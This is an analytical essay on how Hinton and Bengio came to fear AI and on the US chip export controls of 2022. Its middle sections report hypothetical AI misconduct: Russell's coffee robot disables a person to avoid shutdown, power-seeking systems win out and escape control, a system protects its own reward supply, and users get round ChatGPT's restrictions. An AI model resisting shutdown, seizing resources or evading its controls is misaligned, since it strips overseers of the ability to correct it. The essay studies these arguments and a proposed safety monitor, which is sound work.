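Hinton's argument about copies explains how digital AI could overtake people. He judged how close it had come partly by its ability to explain jokes. PaLM, a large language model that Google had announced in April 2022, could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus. He later tested ChatGPT on a joke of his own, "Fox News is an oxy moron", which he had just written in reply to an interview request. ChatGPT explained that he was calling Fox fake news, and when he pointed out the space in "oxy moron", it added that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin. Because the joke was so new, ChatGPT is unlikely to have memorised an explanation of it.

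By May 2023 Hinton thought that AI might surpass people in five to twenty years, between 2028 and 2043. Even 2043 is 27 years earlier than his 2015 forecast. His dates deserve less confidence than the mechanism behind them. In 2016 he predicted that by 2021 AI would be much better than clinicians at reading medical images. In 2024 he admitted that he had been wrong and said it would take another five to ten years.

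### From faster learning to loss of control

If Hinton is right about copying, digital systems can gather knowledge much faster than people can. That does not mean they will have hostile goals, or any goals of their own. A system could contain all the knowledge in every library and still only answer questions.

Hinton fills this gap with essentially the same argument about instrumental goals that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made years earlier, in which gaining control helps achieve almost any other goal. He expects people to let AI systems set such goals for themselves because that makes the systems more effective. He told Toronto Life that a general orders soldiers to defeat the other side and does not tell them when to pull each trigger. Hinton's endorsement has some value because he knows how these systems learn, but he did not discover the argument separately.

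Hinton also argues from evolution. According to Gardels's summary of a lecture Hinton gave at Oxford in 2024, if superintelligent systems compete, the ones that seize the most resources will win, so competition will favour aggressive systems. No system would have to reason its way to wanting power, since those that happened to seek it would replace the others. But this would require systems to gain resources or copy themselves without human permission. As long as companies choose which models to run, selection favours whatever the companies and their customers want, which could include obedience.

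Hinton is much less certain about this part than about learning. When Lazarus pressed him for the probability that AI would wipe out billions of people, he first declined to give a number. He then said 50%, on the "very sloppy" principle that one should give even odds to two alternatives one barely understands. This figure reflects ignorance, so it should not count as a second estimate alongside anyone else's.

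### Roger Grosse and the decision to speak

In the 2024 interview with Thompson, Hinton said he became acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. Around March, he said, he began talking to others who were frightened of it, including Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto; they encouraged him to go public, and he then decided to leave Google. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he told the company in March, and Fortune (2023) dates the resignation to April. The news became public on 1 May. Hinton also had other reasons to retire, since he was 75 and finding technical work harder.

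Grosse had been connected to work on AI safety for some time. In autumn 2021 he gave a Toronto seminar on the subject, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can deep learning research inform long-term AI safety?* lists the suggested readings. One was Bostrom's 2012 paper on what advanced AI would want. Another was a forecast of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. The third, co-written by MIRI researchers, was about whether training could produce a system with an objective of its own, much as evolution produced people who pursue aims at odds with spreading their genes. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed Grosse among 24 recipients of funding totaling $14.5 million. By the end of 2023 he was also working for Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

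Grosse was therefore a direct link between Hinton and the rationalist literature, but he was also an expert in deep learning who had changed his mind about timing. He told University of Toronto Magazine that he had followed the discussions of AI risk "for a long time" and had more or less accepted that very powerful AI would end badly, but had thought such AI was far away. As late as 2019 he would have said that deep learning could not reason.

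If Hinton's chronology is right, Grosse influenced his decision to speak but not his belief that digital intelligence might be superior. Consistent with this, Toronto Life also reports that Grosse urged him to speak up. But when worried researchers encourage like-minded colleagues to go public, and nobody does the same for the unworried, the public statements will make scientists look more worried than they are, even if each statement is sincere and well founded.

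The chronology rests mainly on Hinton's own account, which he gave more than a year later. He also told Lazarus on the day the news broke that he had been unable to sleep for months, which supports that account. Other accounts make the order of events less clear. Gardels attributes the change to GPT-4, which came out in mid-March 2023, when the conversations were already starting. Rothman emphasises ChatGPT, and Lazarus emphasises PaLM. All three could have contributed, but people often remember a gradual change as a single moment.

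Hinton had been around people who were worried about AI before March. He met Bostrom in 2015 and had worked at the same university as Grosse for years, and David Duvenaud, another Toronto colleague, had begun to specialise in AI safety in about 2021. The argument about copies also had a precedent in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which listed easy copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds. Hinton may have absorbed more of this than he remembers. But years of exposure did not alarm him, and he changed his mind when he tried to build the alternative to digital AI and found it worse. His judgement about learning is therefore substantially independent of the rationalists'. Bengio has since used the same argument, so he does not supply a separate version of it. Hinton's views on control owe more to ideas already in circulation.

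### What Hinton recommends

Hinton had no plan to offer when he left Google. He said he wished he had a simple solution, and told Lazarus there was no chance of a pause because China would not join. That October he and 23 other experts asked leading AI laboratories to spend a third of their research budgets on making systems safe and ethical. By 2024 he wanted governments to compel companies to invest heavily in safety, as they compel other industries to protect the environment. He shares these proposals with a large group, so they are poor evidence of what he would have recommended alone.

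His best-known proposal of 2025 was more his own. He suggested that developers give AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more intelligent than they are. He had mentioned mothers and babies to Khatchadourian in 2015 as the one case in which the weaker party keeps some control, and he repeated the example to Lazarus in 2023, explaining that a mother "can't stand the baby crying". His proposal turned that example into a design goal, but nobody knows how to reliably build into a machine the instincts that evolution gave mothers.

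Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* describes people at a Toronto conference debating "maternal AI" the day after Hinton spoke there. The author complains that many of them accepted as fact that superintelligence is coming, "based on Hinton's word alone". Goldman calls such people non-discriminating reflectors, and their agreement with Hinton adds no evidence beyond his own word.

Hinton also recommends choosing training data more carefully. Workday quotes him asking whether anyone would teach a child to read with the diaries of serial killers. His advice comes from his own work in the early days of neural networks, when he set up a computer mouse so that one button made a weight slightly larger and another made it smaller, and found it very hard to improve a network by hand. He told Thompson that the way to get an empathetic model is to train it on data that exhibits empathy.

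None of these proposals limits compute. In October 2025, however, Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, organised the statement. Two years earlier Hinton had thought even a pause impossible, so he came to support a ban well after he began to fear AI, and he did so by joining an existing campaign.

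## Bengio's route: eight years of contact before a change of mind

Hinton encountered the rationalist argument only occasionally before 2023, but Bengio had a student who kept raising it. David Krueger joined Bengio's laboratory at the University of Montreal in 2013, already worried that AI could cause human extinction. *David Scott Krueger*, a profile published by Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, confirms that he did graduate work with Bengio. Krueger's worry came partly from his own pessimism about competition between people, companies and countries. He also knew that people in obscure corners of the internet were making similar arguments, which he thought were pretty good.

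### The 2015 argument

The dispute became open after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. In a recollection published in 2026, Krueger wrote that Bengio said people were worried because they "read too much science fiction", and went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger. Bengio then sent the broadcast to the laboratory's mailing list, with an article about the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, which started a thread of 66 replies, 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. Krueger also remembers Bengio arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

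Krueger describes the article as a criticism of the letter. The article was probably Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which mainly attacks journalists for making a mild letter sound frightening. That would explain why Bengio both circulated the article and signed the letter. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), a blog post from that May, lists him among the signatories with Hinton and LeCun. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed too, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, which the Future of Life Institute still hosts, said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". People could agree with that whether they expected catastrophe or found the idea silly.

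Krueger's email, which he reproduces, is more informative than the signatures. In it he quoted the argument about instrumental goals from the research agenda attached to the letter, and linked to interviews about AI risk on the LessWrong wiki. Bengio therefore had that argument in writing eight years before he used it himself.

In an interview the following January, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), Bengio said that runaway self-improvement was "not how AI is built these days", because machines learned slowly from millions of examples. He had once thought that the field should be called artificial stupidity. He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He said the field was "still far from" a machine that understood language, meaning one that could read a paragraph and give reasonable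 answers to any question about it, as a person would.

### Russell's book and the robot that fetches coffee

In 2019 Bengio read a prepublication copy of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that a powerful machine with a fixed and slightly wrong objective would be dangerous. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he understood this intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him or his career. He still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy large benefits first. He was glad that others studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, which he calls "system 2".

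The book seems to have influenced Bengio's thinking more than it influenced his work, judging by a public argument on Facebook that October. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

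Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and someone will switch it off before then with probability *p*. If the robot does nothing, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can first press a button that disables the person, its expected reward rises to 1. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even without hatred or a survival instinct. If pressing the button reduces the reward by *c*, the robot will press it only when *p* is greater than *c*.

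In effect, Zador objected that *c* would be high because people would retaliate, and LeCun objected that designers would make it high on purpose by adding safeguards to the objective, much as carmakers fit brakes. Russell replied that nobody could work out the right objective in advance. He gave the example of Facebook, which by LeCun's own account had stopped maximising clicks after problems surfaced.

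After asking LeCun to respond to Russell's point, Bengio wrote that the dispute was about whether people could solve the problem of misaligned values. He said "it's not clear we can for sure", though he thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suspected that a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. He called for more research and said it was not too early to start thinking about the problem, but added that such machines were "not for tomorrow". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* reported on the exchange on 10 October 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Bengio had by then accepted that control was an open problem, but did not think it was urgent.

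### What ChatGPT changed

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it worked. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and could essentially pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse well enough to be taken for a person. This was close to the standard he had described to Knight in 2016. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning, though he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data.

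Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he hoped would supply the missing system 2 abilities. If scale was already closing part of the gap and a method like his might close the rest, human-level AI could be near. In the August essay, he puts it 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written earlier in 2023, he gives the same range with 95% confidence and says his previous range was 20 to 100 years. These figures are rough, as the differing confidence levels show, but his earliest plausible date had moved from 20 years away to five.

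In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He says he read more about AI safety during the same period and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That autumn he told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that the reasoning was like "one plus one equals two". He had learned from Russell's book that safety was difficult, and the new systems made him think there might be little time to achieve it.

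The FAQ includes a poll that separates these ideas. It asks for the probabilities of four statements. *A* is that within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford. *B* is that someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal. *C* is that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is that existing defences will protect us anyway. Bengio approximates the risk of catastrophe as

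*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, treating them as independent. Suppose a reader puts *B* at 30%, *C* at 40% and *D* at 50%. If they think *A* is only 5% likely, the risk is about 1.5%. If they raise *A* to 60% after seeing a new chatbot, the risk rises to about 17%, although they have learned nothing new about machines' goals.

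A reader who rejects the whole argument about misaligned goals can set *C* to zero. With *A* at 60%, the risk is then 9%, about half the original figure in this made-up example. Bengio made a similar point when he told Lovely that "you don't even need all the complicated arguments" about alignment, because some people want to build machines that are smarter than us and have interests of their own. His concern about what people might do with AI also predates his alarm. He raised it with Knight in 2016 and on Facebook in 2019.

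### New evidence or an old framework?

One interpretation is that eight years of exposure to the arguments did not persuade Bengio, so the new systems must have changed his mind. If so, we would expect him to have changed his mind soon after ChatGPT's release and not before, and to have changed a belief that ChatGPT provides evidence about. Both are true, and he had named the relevant ability seven years earlier, so he did not choose the test afterwards to suit his conclusion.

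The alternative is that Krueger and Russell had already taught him what to fear, and ChatGPT only made him think it might come soon. If so, his reasons in 2023 should come largely from the existing AI safety literature, and most researchers who saw ChatGPT without that preparation should have stayed calm.

The first of those predictions clearly holds. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, posted on 22 May, Bengio (2023) relies on instrumental goals and on "wireheading", in which a system learns to trigger its own reward and then protects that supply above all else. He cites Russell, Bostrom and other writers on AI safety, and thanks Krueger for comments on the draft. He could hardly have learned about wireheading from conversations with ChatGPT. Those conversations did provide some evidence about control, since he notes that users got round the restrictions its developers had trained into it within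 a few months.

The evidence for the second prediction is thinner. Bengio told Obsolete he guessed that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from 0.1% to perhaps 5%. He laughed as he said it, but if he was roughly right, most researchers saw the same systems and still paid no attention to the risk. Knowing the argument beforehand was not enough either. LeCun had debated Russell's argument in the same thread as Bengio, and he did not change his mind after ChatGPT.

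Bengio's explanation of his resistance weakens the first interpretation. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, that he had paid little attention to loss of control because he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He said that after ChatGPT, love for his children overcame this. If he was avoiding the subject, the fact that years of exposure to the argument did not persuade him is weak evidence of how strong it is.

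The 2023 essay already describes him as "somehow looking the other way", so this explanation is not just hindsight from 2026. But that essay starts its account of the change with ChatGPT and the new timelines, while later accounts give more weight to his family. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he did not take the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He was also not avoiding the subject entirely in 2019, since he examined Russell's argument carefully in the Facebook thread and conceded much of it.

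Love for a grandchild is not evidence about AI, and it can make a person exaggerate a danger as easily as pride in their work can make them ignore it. It is more reassuring that Bengio then talked to people who thought everything would be fine, hoping somebody would have an answer, and came away unconvinced. The FAQ, which grew out of such conversations, replies to more than twenty objections. This comes close to the kind of testing that the philosopher Alvin Goldman says lets a second expert's agreement count as evidence. But Bengio wrote both sides of the dialogue, so the test would be stronger if the sceptics had judged the answers.

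Each interpretation is right about one of Bengio's beliefs. He formed his view of timing by watching systems he was well qualified to judge, and the rationalists had little influence on it. He learned the argument about misaligned goals from Krueger and Russell, who both knew the rationalists' work, and endorsed it after considering it as an expert.

### "Without talking to each other"

Bengio made his claim about Hinton to TIME in late August 2023, and the public dates are consistent with it. Bengio signed the pause letter in March, before Hinton's departure from Google became news on 1 May, so he could not have been following Hinton's public example. Hinton dates his own alarm to the beginning of the year, before the letter, so he was not simply following Bengio's. It is harder to establish whether they spoke privately that winter, and the evidence that they did not is Bengio's word.

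Bengio and Hinton were certainly in contact by 22 May, because *How Rogue AIs may Arise* thanks Hinton for feedback on the draft. The FAQ then used Hinton's argument that digital machines can share what they learn far faster than people can, and the August essay credits the idea to a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May. In October both men co-authored *Managing AI Risks* (2023), an appeal to AI laboratories to spend more on safety, with Russell and Krueger, among others. So Bengio's statement may well be true of his first conclusion, but by the time he made the statement, part of his published case came from Hinton.

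TIME also reports that Hinton and Bengio separately estimated 5 to 20 years. Hinton had given that range in public by early May, before Bengio published it in the FAQ. Bengio may have settled on it earlier, but the exact match is little evidence that they reached it independently.

Even if Hinton and Bengio had never discussed the risk with each other, their opinions would not have been fully independent. TIME describes Hinton as Bengio's mentor, and they had worked on the same methods for decades. Each also knew someone nearby who took the danger seriously: Krueger in Montreal for Bengio, and Grosse in Toronto for Hinton. Both were reacting to large language models, so if fluent text made those models seem more capable than they were, it could have misled both men.

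Hinton and Bengio did notice different things, however. Hinton had tried to build an analog alternative to digital models and found that it lost the advantage of easy copying. Bengio had been working on reasoning and saw the gap closing before his own method was ready. If one of them was wrong about his own subject, that would not explain why the other changed his mind. Together they provide more evidence about timing than either does alone, but less than two strangers would.

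### Scientist AI and a more hopeful Bengio

Bengio's main response to the danger has been to look for a different way to build AI. He wrote in May 2023 that the safest kind he could imagine would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. The idea of a machine that answers questions and has no goals of its own already existed, and his post cites a 2017 paper on such "oracles". His contribution is a proposed method of training one, which he calls Scientist AI. He is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit launched in June 2025 with money from several foundations, including some that specialise in existential risk.

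Developers first train an ordinary language model to imitate human writing, then reward it for responses that people like. Bengio thinks the first stage can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and the second can teach a model to please people or cheat. A Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but with most sentences labeled as something somebody said and a small number, such as proved theorems and scientific measurements, labeled as true.

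The system would then look for the facts that best explain all the data, including why people said what they did. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, it could infer that they shared a false belief, because this also fits the other evidence about the planet. A user could then ask how likely a claim is to be true, rather than what a person would say about it.

In the short term, such a predictor could check the actions of existing AI agents and block those it predicted were too likely to cause harm. Bengio also wants to turn it into an agent by asking it which action would probably achieve a user's goal safely. He had warned in the FAQ that this step could be dangerous, since a simple program wrapped around a harmless oracle can produce an autonomous agent. The agent might also search until it found a harmful action that the predictor wrongly rated as safe. His answer is to have the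 predictor estimate how reliable each of its judgements is and reject questions when that estimate is too low.

In January 2026 Bengio told the journalist Sharon Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (*AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, 2026). Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how to fix the problem. He attributes the change mainly to mathematical work on the conditions under which a system would almost certainly not cause harm on its own initiative. He had not yet published this work when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in April. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports critics' objections that the method may be less solid in practice and may arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. His optimism therefore rests on a theory that only a working system could test.

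Bengio remains worried about AI. He now thinks catastrophe is probably more likely to come from a small group using AI to establish a dictatorship than from loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. He wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. Most urgently, he asks companies to stop using AI to design its successors when they cannot trust it. In 2023 he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe. He declines to update that estimate because he has no scientific way to calculate one, but he considers even a 1% chance unacceptable.

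Bengio has moved away from MIRI's view of the technical problem and from its campaign for a halt. He learned much of the argument about misaligned goals from literature that MIRI helped create, but he believes researchers can solve the problem in a reasonable number of years. If he were merely repeating the rationalists, he would be unlikely to disagree with them on this point. But he and MIRI also agree less than they did in 2023 about how hard AI is to control.

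## The national-security route: the chip export controls of October 2022

American export controls long predate worry about AI. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a joint committee, CoCom, to keep computers and other militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom closed in 1994, but the United States continued to restrict sales to particular foreign organisations through its Entity List. Exporters need a license to supply anyone on the list, and the government usually refuses. The United States added the complex that develops China's nuclear weapons in June 1997, according to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

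### Supercomputers and Huawei

Fear of nuclear weapons also led the United States to withhold chips from Chinese supercomputers. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship its Xeon processors to several supercomputer projects in China. Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) that it applied and the department refused. In February 2015 the government put China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), it did so because the university had built its Tianhe supercomputers with American processors and officials believed that China used the machines in "nuclear explosive activities".

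After the ban, the university built new supercomputers that still used the banned Intel chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the university had since bought goods under another name, using four additional addresses. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the 2015 policy completely ineffective against sales through shell companies.

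Export controls gained a firmer legal basis in August 2018, when President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defence bill. The previous export law had expired in 2001, and presidents had kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. The 2018 act became the main legal authority for the 2022 rules.

The most powerful tool, the foreign direct product rule, came from the campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that this did little at first, because suppliers argued that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration responded with the rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with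 American technology. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses American equipment, so Washington could stop it from making chips for Huawei. The administration also added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines.

By the end of 2020, the United States had passed a permanent export-control law, found a way to apply its controls to foreign factories, and seen a ban fail because it depended on knowing who the buyer was, all without needing any forecast about AI.

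### Khan and Flynn's argument

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank founded in 2019, developed the case for using these tools on chips more broadly. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) is the best short statement of that case.

Khan and Flynn start with the cost of making the best chips. A leading factory costs more than $10 billion, so few companies can compete. They counted 94 companies that made or planned to make chips with transistors of 180 nanometres or smaller, but only three at 5 nanometres, then the most advanced size.

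These factories depend on specialised equipment, which can account for 80% of construction costs. Three countries, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, controlled over 90% of the equipment market, while China produced about 2%. Only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to mass-produce the smallest transistors. China was spending heavily, and its subsidies to SMIC exceeded 40% of the company's revenue, compared with roughly 1–3% for the leading foreign chipmakers. But most of the money went into factories that relied on imported machines. If the three countries stopped selling China the machines, its existing stock would gradually wear out. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

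China would then have to import its advanced chips, and the democracies that made them could decide what it used them for. Khan and Flynn wanted the democracies to keep selling chips for peaceful commercial purposes and refuse only China's military and surveillance apparatus. Cutting off civilian customers would drive them to Chinese chipmakers and weaken the dependence on imports that the plan relied on.

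Khan and Flynn justified the plan by pointing to weapons, surveillance and human rights. They list AI with 5G, autonomous drones and nuclear weapons design among several technologies that need good chips, and they do not discuss losing control of AI. The last step of their plan is the weakest because it requires officials to tell peaceful buyers from military ones, which had already proved hard in the Intel case.

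### What the rules restricted

Three weeks before the rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser announced the doctrine behind them. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. This went beyond the 2021 recommendation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, to stay at least two generations ahead.

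Sullivan also cited the chip restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's army. The idea for those restrictions had come from plans for China. According to The Wire China, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States should not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China.

Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, explained in Brookings' *Global China* (2022) how officials chose what to restrict. He said it made no sense to restrict something that China could replicate overnight or that a company in another country would sell instead. Chipmaking equipment is extremely hard to copy, and the possibility of foreign companies selling it was a reason to bring in allies. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records that, after the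 rules appeared, export officials tied them to Sullivan's phrase at a public briefing.

The rules came out on 7 October 2022. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a license to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- bits per operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800
- data rate to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

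A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the rule multiplies operations per second by the number of bits to put different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip reaches the threshold of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold for data transfer, so it met both conditions.

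Link speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, as Hinton's identical copies do when they average what they have learned. CSIS explains that officials wanted to restrict data-centre chips but not the fast chips in video game consoles. The link-speed condition also meant that Nvidia could soon offer Chinese customers the A800 without a license. It calculated as fast as the A100, but its links ran at only 400 gigabytes per second.

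The limits on equipment depended on what a factory could make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives three thresholds:

| Type of chip | Factories covered |
|---|---|
| Logic, which does the calculating | 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller, with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors |
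| DRAM, short-term memory | 18 nanometres or smaller |
| NAND, long-term storage | 128 layers or more |

By default, the government would deny licenses for exports to Chinese-owned factories above these thresholds, but it would decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. The rules also restricted the components China would need to build its own chipmaking machines, and used the foreign direct product rule to cover AI chips made abroad with American technology.

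Advanced chip factories rely on engineers from the equipment makers, who often stay on site to solve problems and make repairs. The rules therefore required "US persons", a category that includes American citizens and companies, to get a license before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, even if the goods involved were foreign and otherwise outside American control. Earlier limits of this kind generally applied only to people who knew they were helping a prohibited project, such as a missile program. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that this was hard to know in China because the country's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian and military industry.

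Officials justified the rules almost entirely by what China's government might do with the technology. They listed the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, faster military decisions and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. They treated AI as a tool that a rival could use and never suggested that it might escape anyone's control.

The government broadly followed Khan and Flynn on equipment, though it set a narrower threshold than the 45 nanometres they had proposed for the machines that print circuits. It went much further than they had on chips by cutting off civilian customers too. CSIS attributes this to military-civil fusion and the failure of the 2015 ban. If officials could not separate China's army from its companies, they could stop sales to the army only by stopping sales to everyone. The most drastic part of the policy was therefore a response to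 an old enforcement problem, and explaining it does not require any special theory of AI.

### Changes since 2022 and the diffusion rule

In October 2023 the government closed the A800 loophole by dropping link speed as a condition, and extended the controls to the overseas facilities of companies based in China. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more equipment made outside the United States.

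The 2022 controls restricted what China could buy or make, while the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was a separate system for controlling sales of AI chips worldwide. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, partly because officials feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) had reported that a cap on sales could apply to countries all over the world. The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* cites a critic who accepted restrictions on China but thought those on 120 other countries much harder to justify.

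Michael Horowitz, a defence official who worked on the diffusion rule, told The Wire China that having more American chips abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but that tighter US restrictions leave more room for Chinese competitors. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, a decision that left the 2022 controls on China in place.

The administration did loosen those controls in other ways. It used them as leverage in trade talks, and in August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell China two AI chips it had earlier banned, in return for 15% of the revenue. That December, Trump said he would also allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25% share. The H200 scores more than three times the limit under the 2022 formula.

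Nvidia also disputed claims that smugglers were taking its chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but The Wire China reported in September 2025 that evidence of smuggling was growing.

Khan and Flynn's forecast has proved only partly right. A year after the rules appeared, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that loopholes had allowed Chinese firms to make strategically significant advances in chip manufacturing. But in June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than the country needed.

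### The people who carried the idea into government

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on AI were the two institutions outside government that most influenced thinking on the policy. Jason Matheny led CSET, where Khan, Chhabra and Ben Buchanan co-wrote reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire led research at the commission. By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration, at the National Security Council or the White House science office.

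The team had instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. With Sullivan's backing they added AI chips to the plan, and Biden approved it by early 2022. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect because he won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The team wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100. In December 2022, Slesinger guessed in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* that the controls came from a small White House team with strong political cover and a leader who knew how to get things done in government. He had no inside knowledge, but later reporting largely supports him.

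Two members of the wider group had clear ties to people who worried about existential risk. Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. Flynn had been assistant director of that institute's centre for AI governance, but he only helped write the argument and was not among those who took it into the White House. For Khan, Buchanan and Chhabra, the visible connection is CSET, which Open Philanthropy helped to found with large grants. This is a weaker tie than having worked at an institute devoted to existential risk. Chhabra had also worked at Brookings, an older Washington think tank that published Khan and Flynn's paper in a series on China.

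Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argues that these ties explain the policy. Longtermism, a view common in effective altruism, holds that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority. The article notes that Matheny had called human survival a neglected topic and found it hard to think of a more important one. In September 2020 he urged Congress to adopt export controls on chipmaking equipment together with allies. A follow-up, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), treats effective altruism's influence on China policy as the movement's most dangerous effect.

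Jacobin is right about Matheny's interests and access, but some of its other evidence is weak. It suggests that the rules' warning about supercomputers and nuclear weapons could have come from a CSET paper, but the government had given the same reason in February 2015, four years before CSET existed, and the 2022 rules cite that decision. Jacobin also links longtermism to Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the national security commission. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum link post to the article, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, objects that many people have warned about AI without being longtermists.

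Other supporters of tougher controls came to the issue through their work on China. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser from 2019, had been a newspaper correspondent there and then a Marine intelligence officer. Liza Tobin was a China director on the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden. When the Trump administration allowed chip sales to resume in 2025, she said the decision had given China a way past its biggest constraint in the AI race.

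### Would similar controls have come anyway?

Some tightening would very probably have happened without Matheny and Flynn's circle. Trump's officials had already cut off Huawei, listed SMIC and pressed the Dutch before anyone from CSET entered the Biden White House. McGuire himself gives those officials some of the credit. He says the analysts saw that chips were a chokepoint, but the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". Both parties in Congress welcomed the 2022 rules, and Republicans asked for more.

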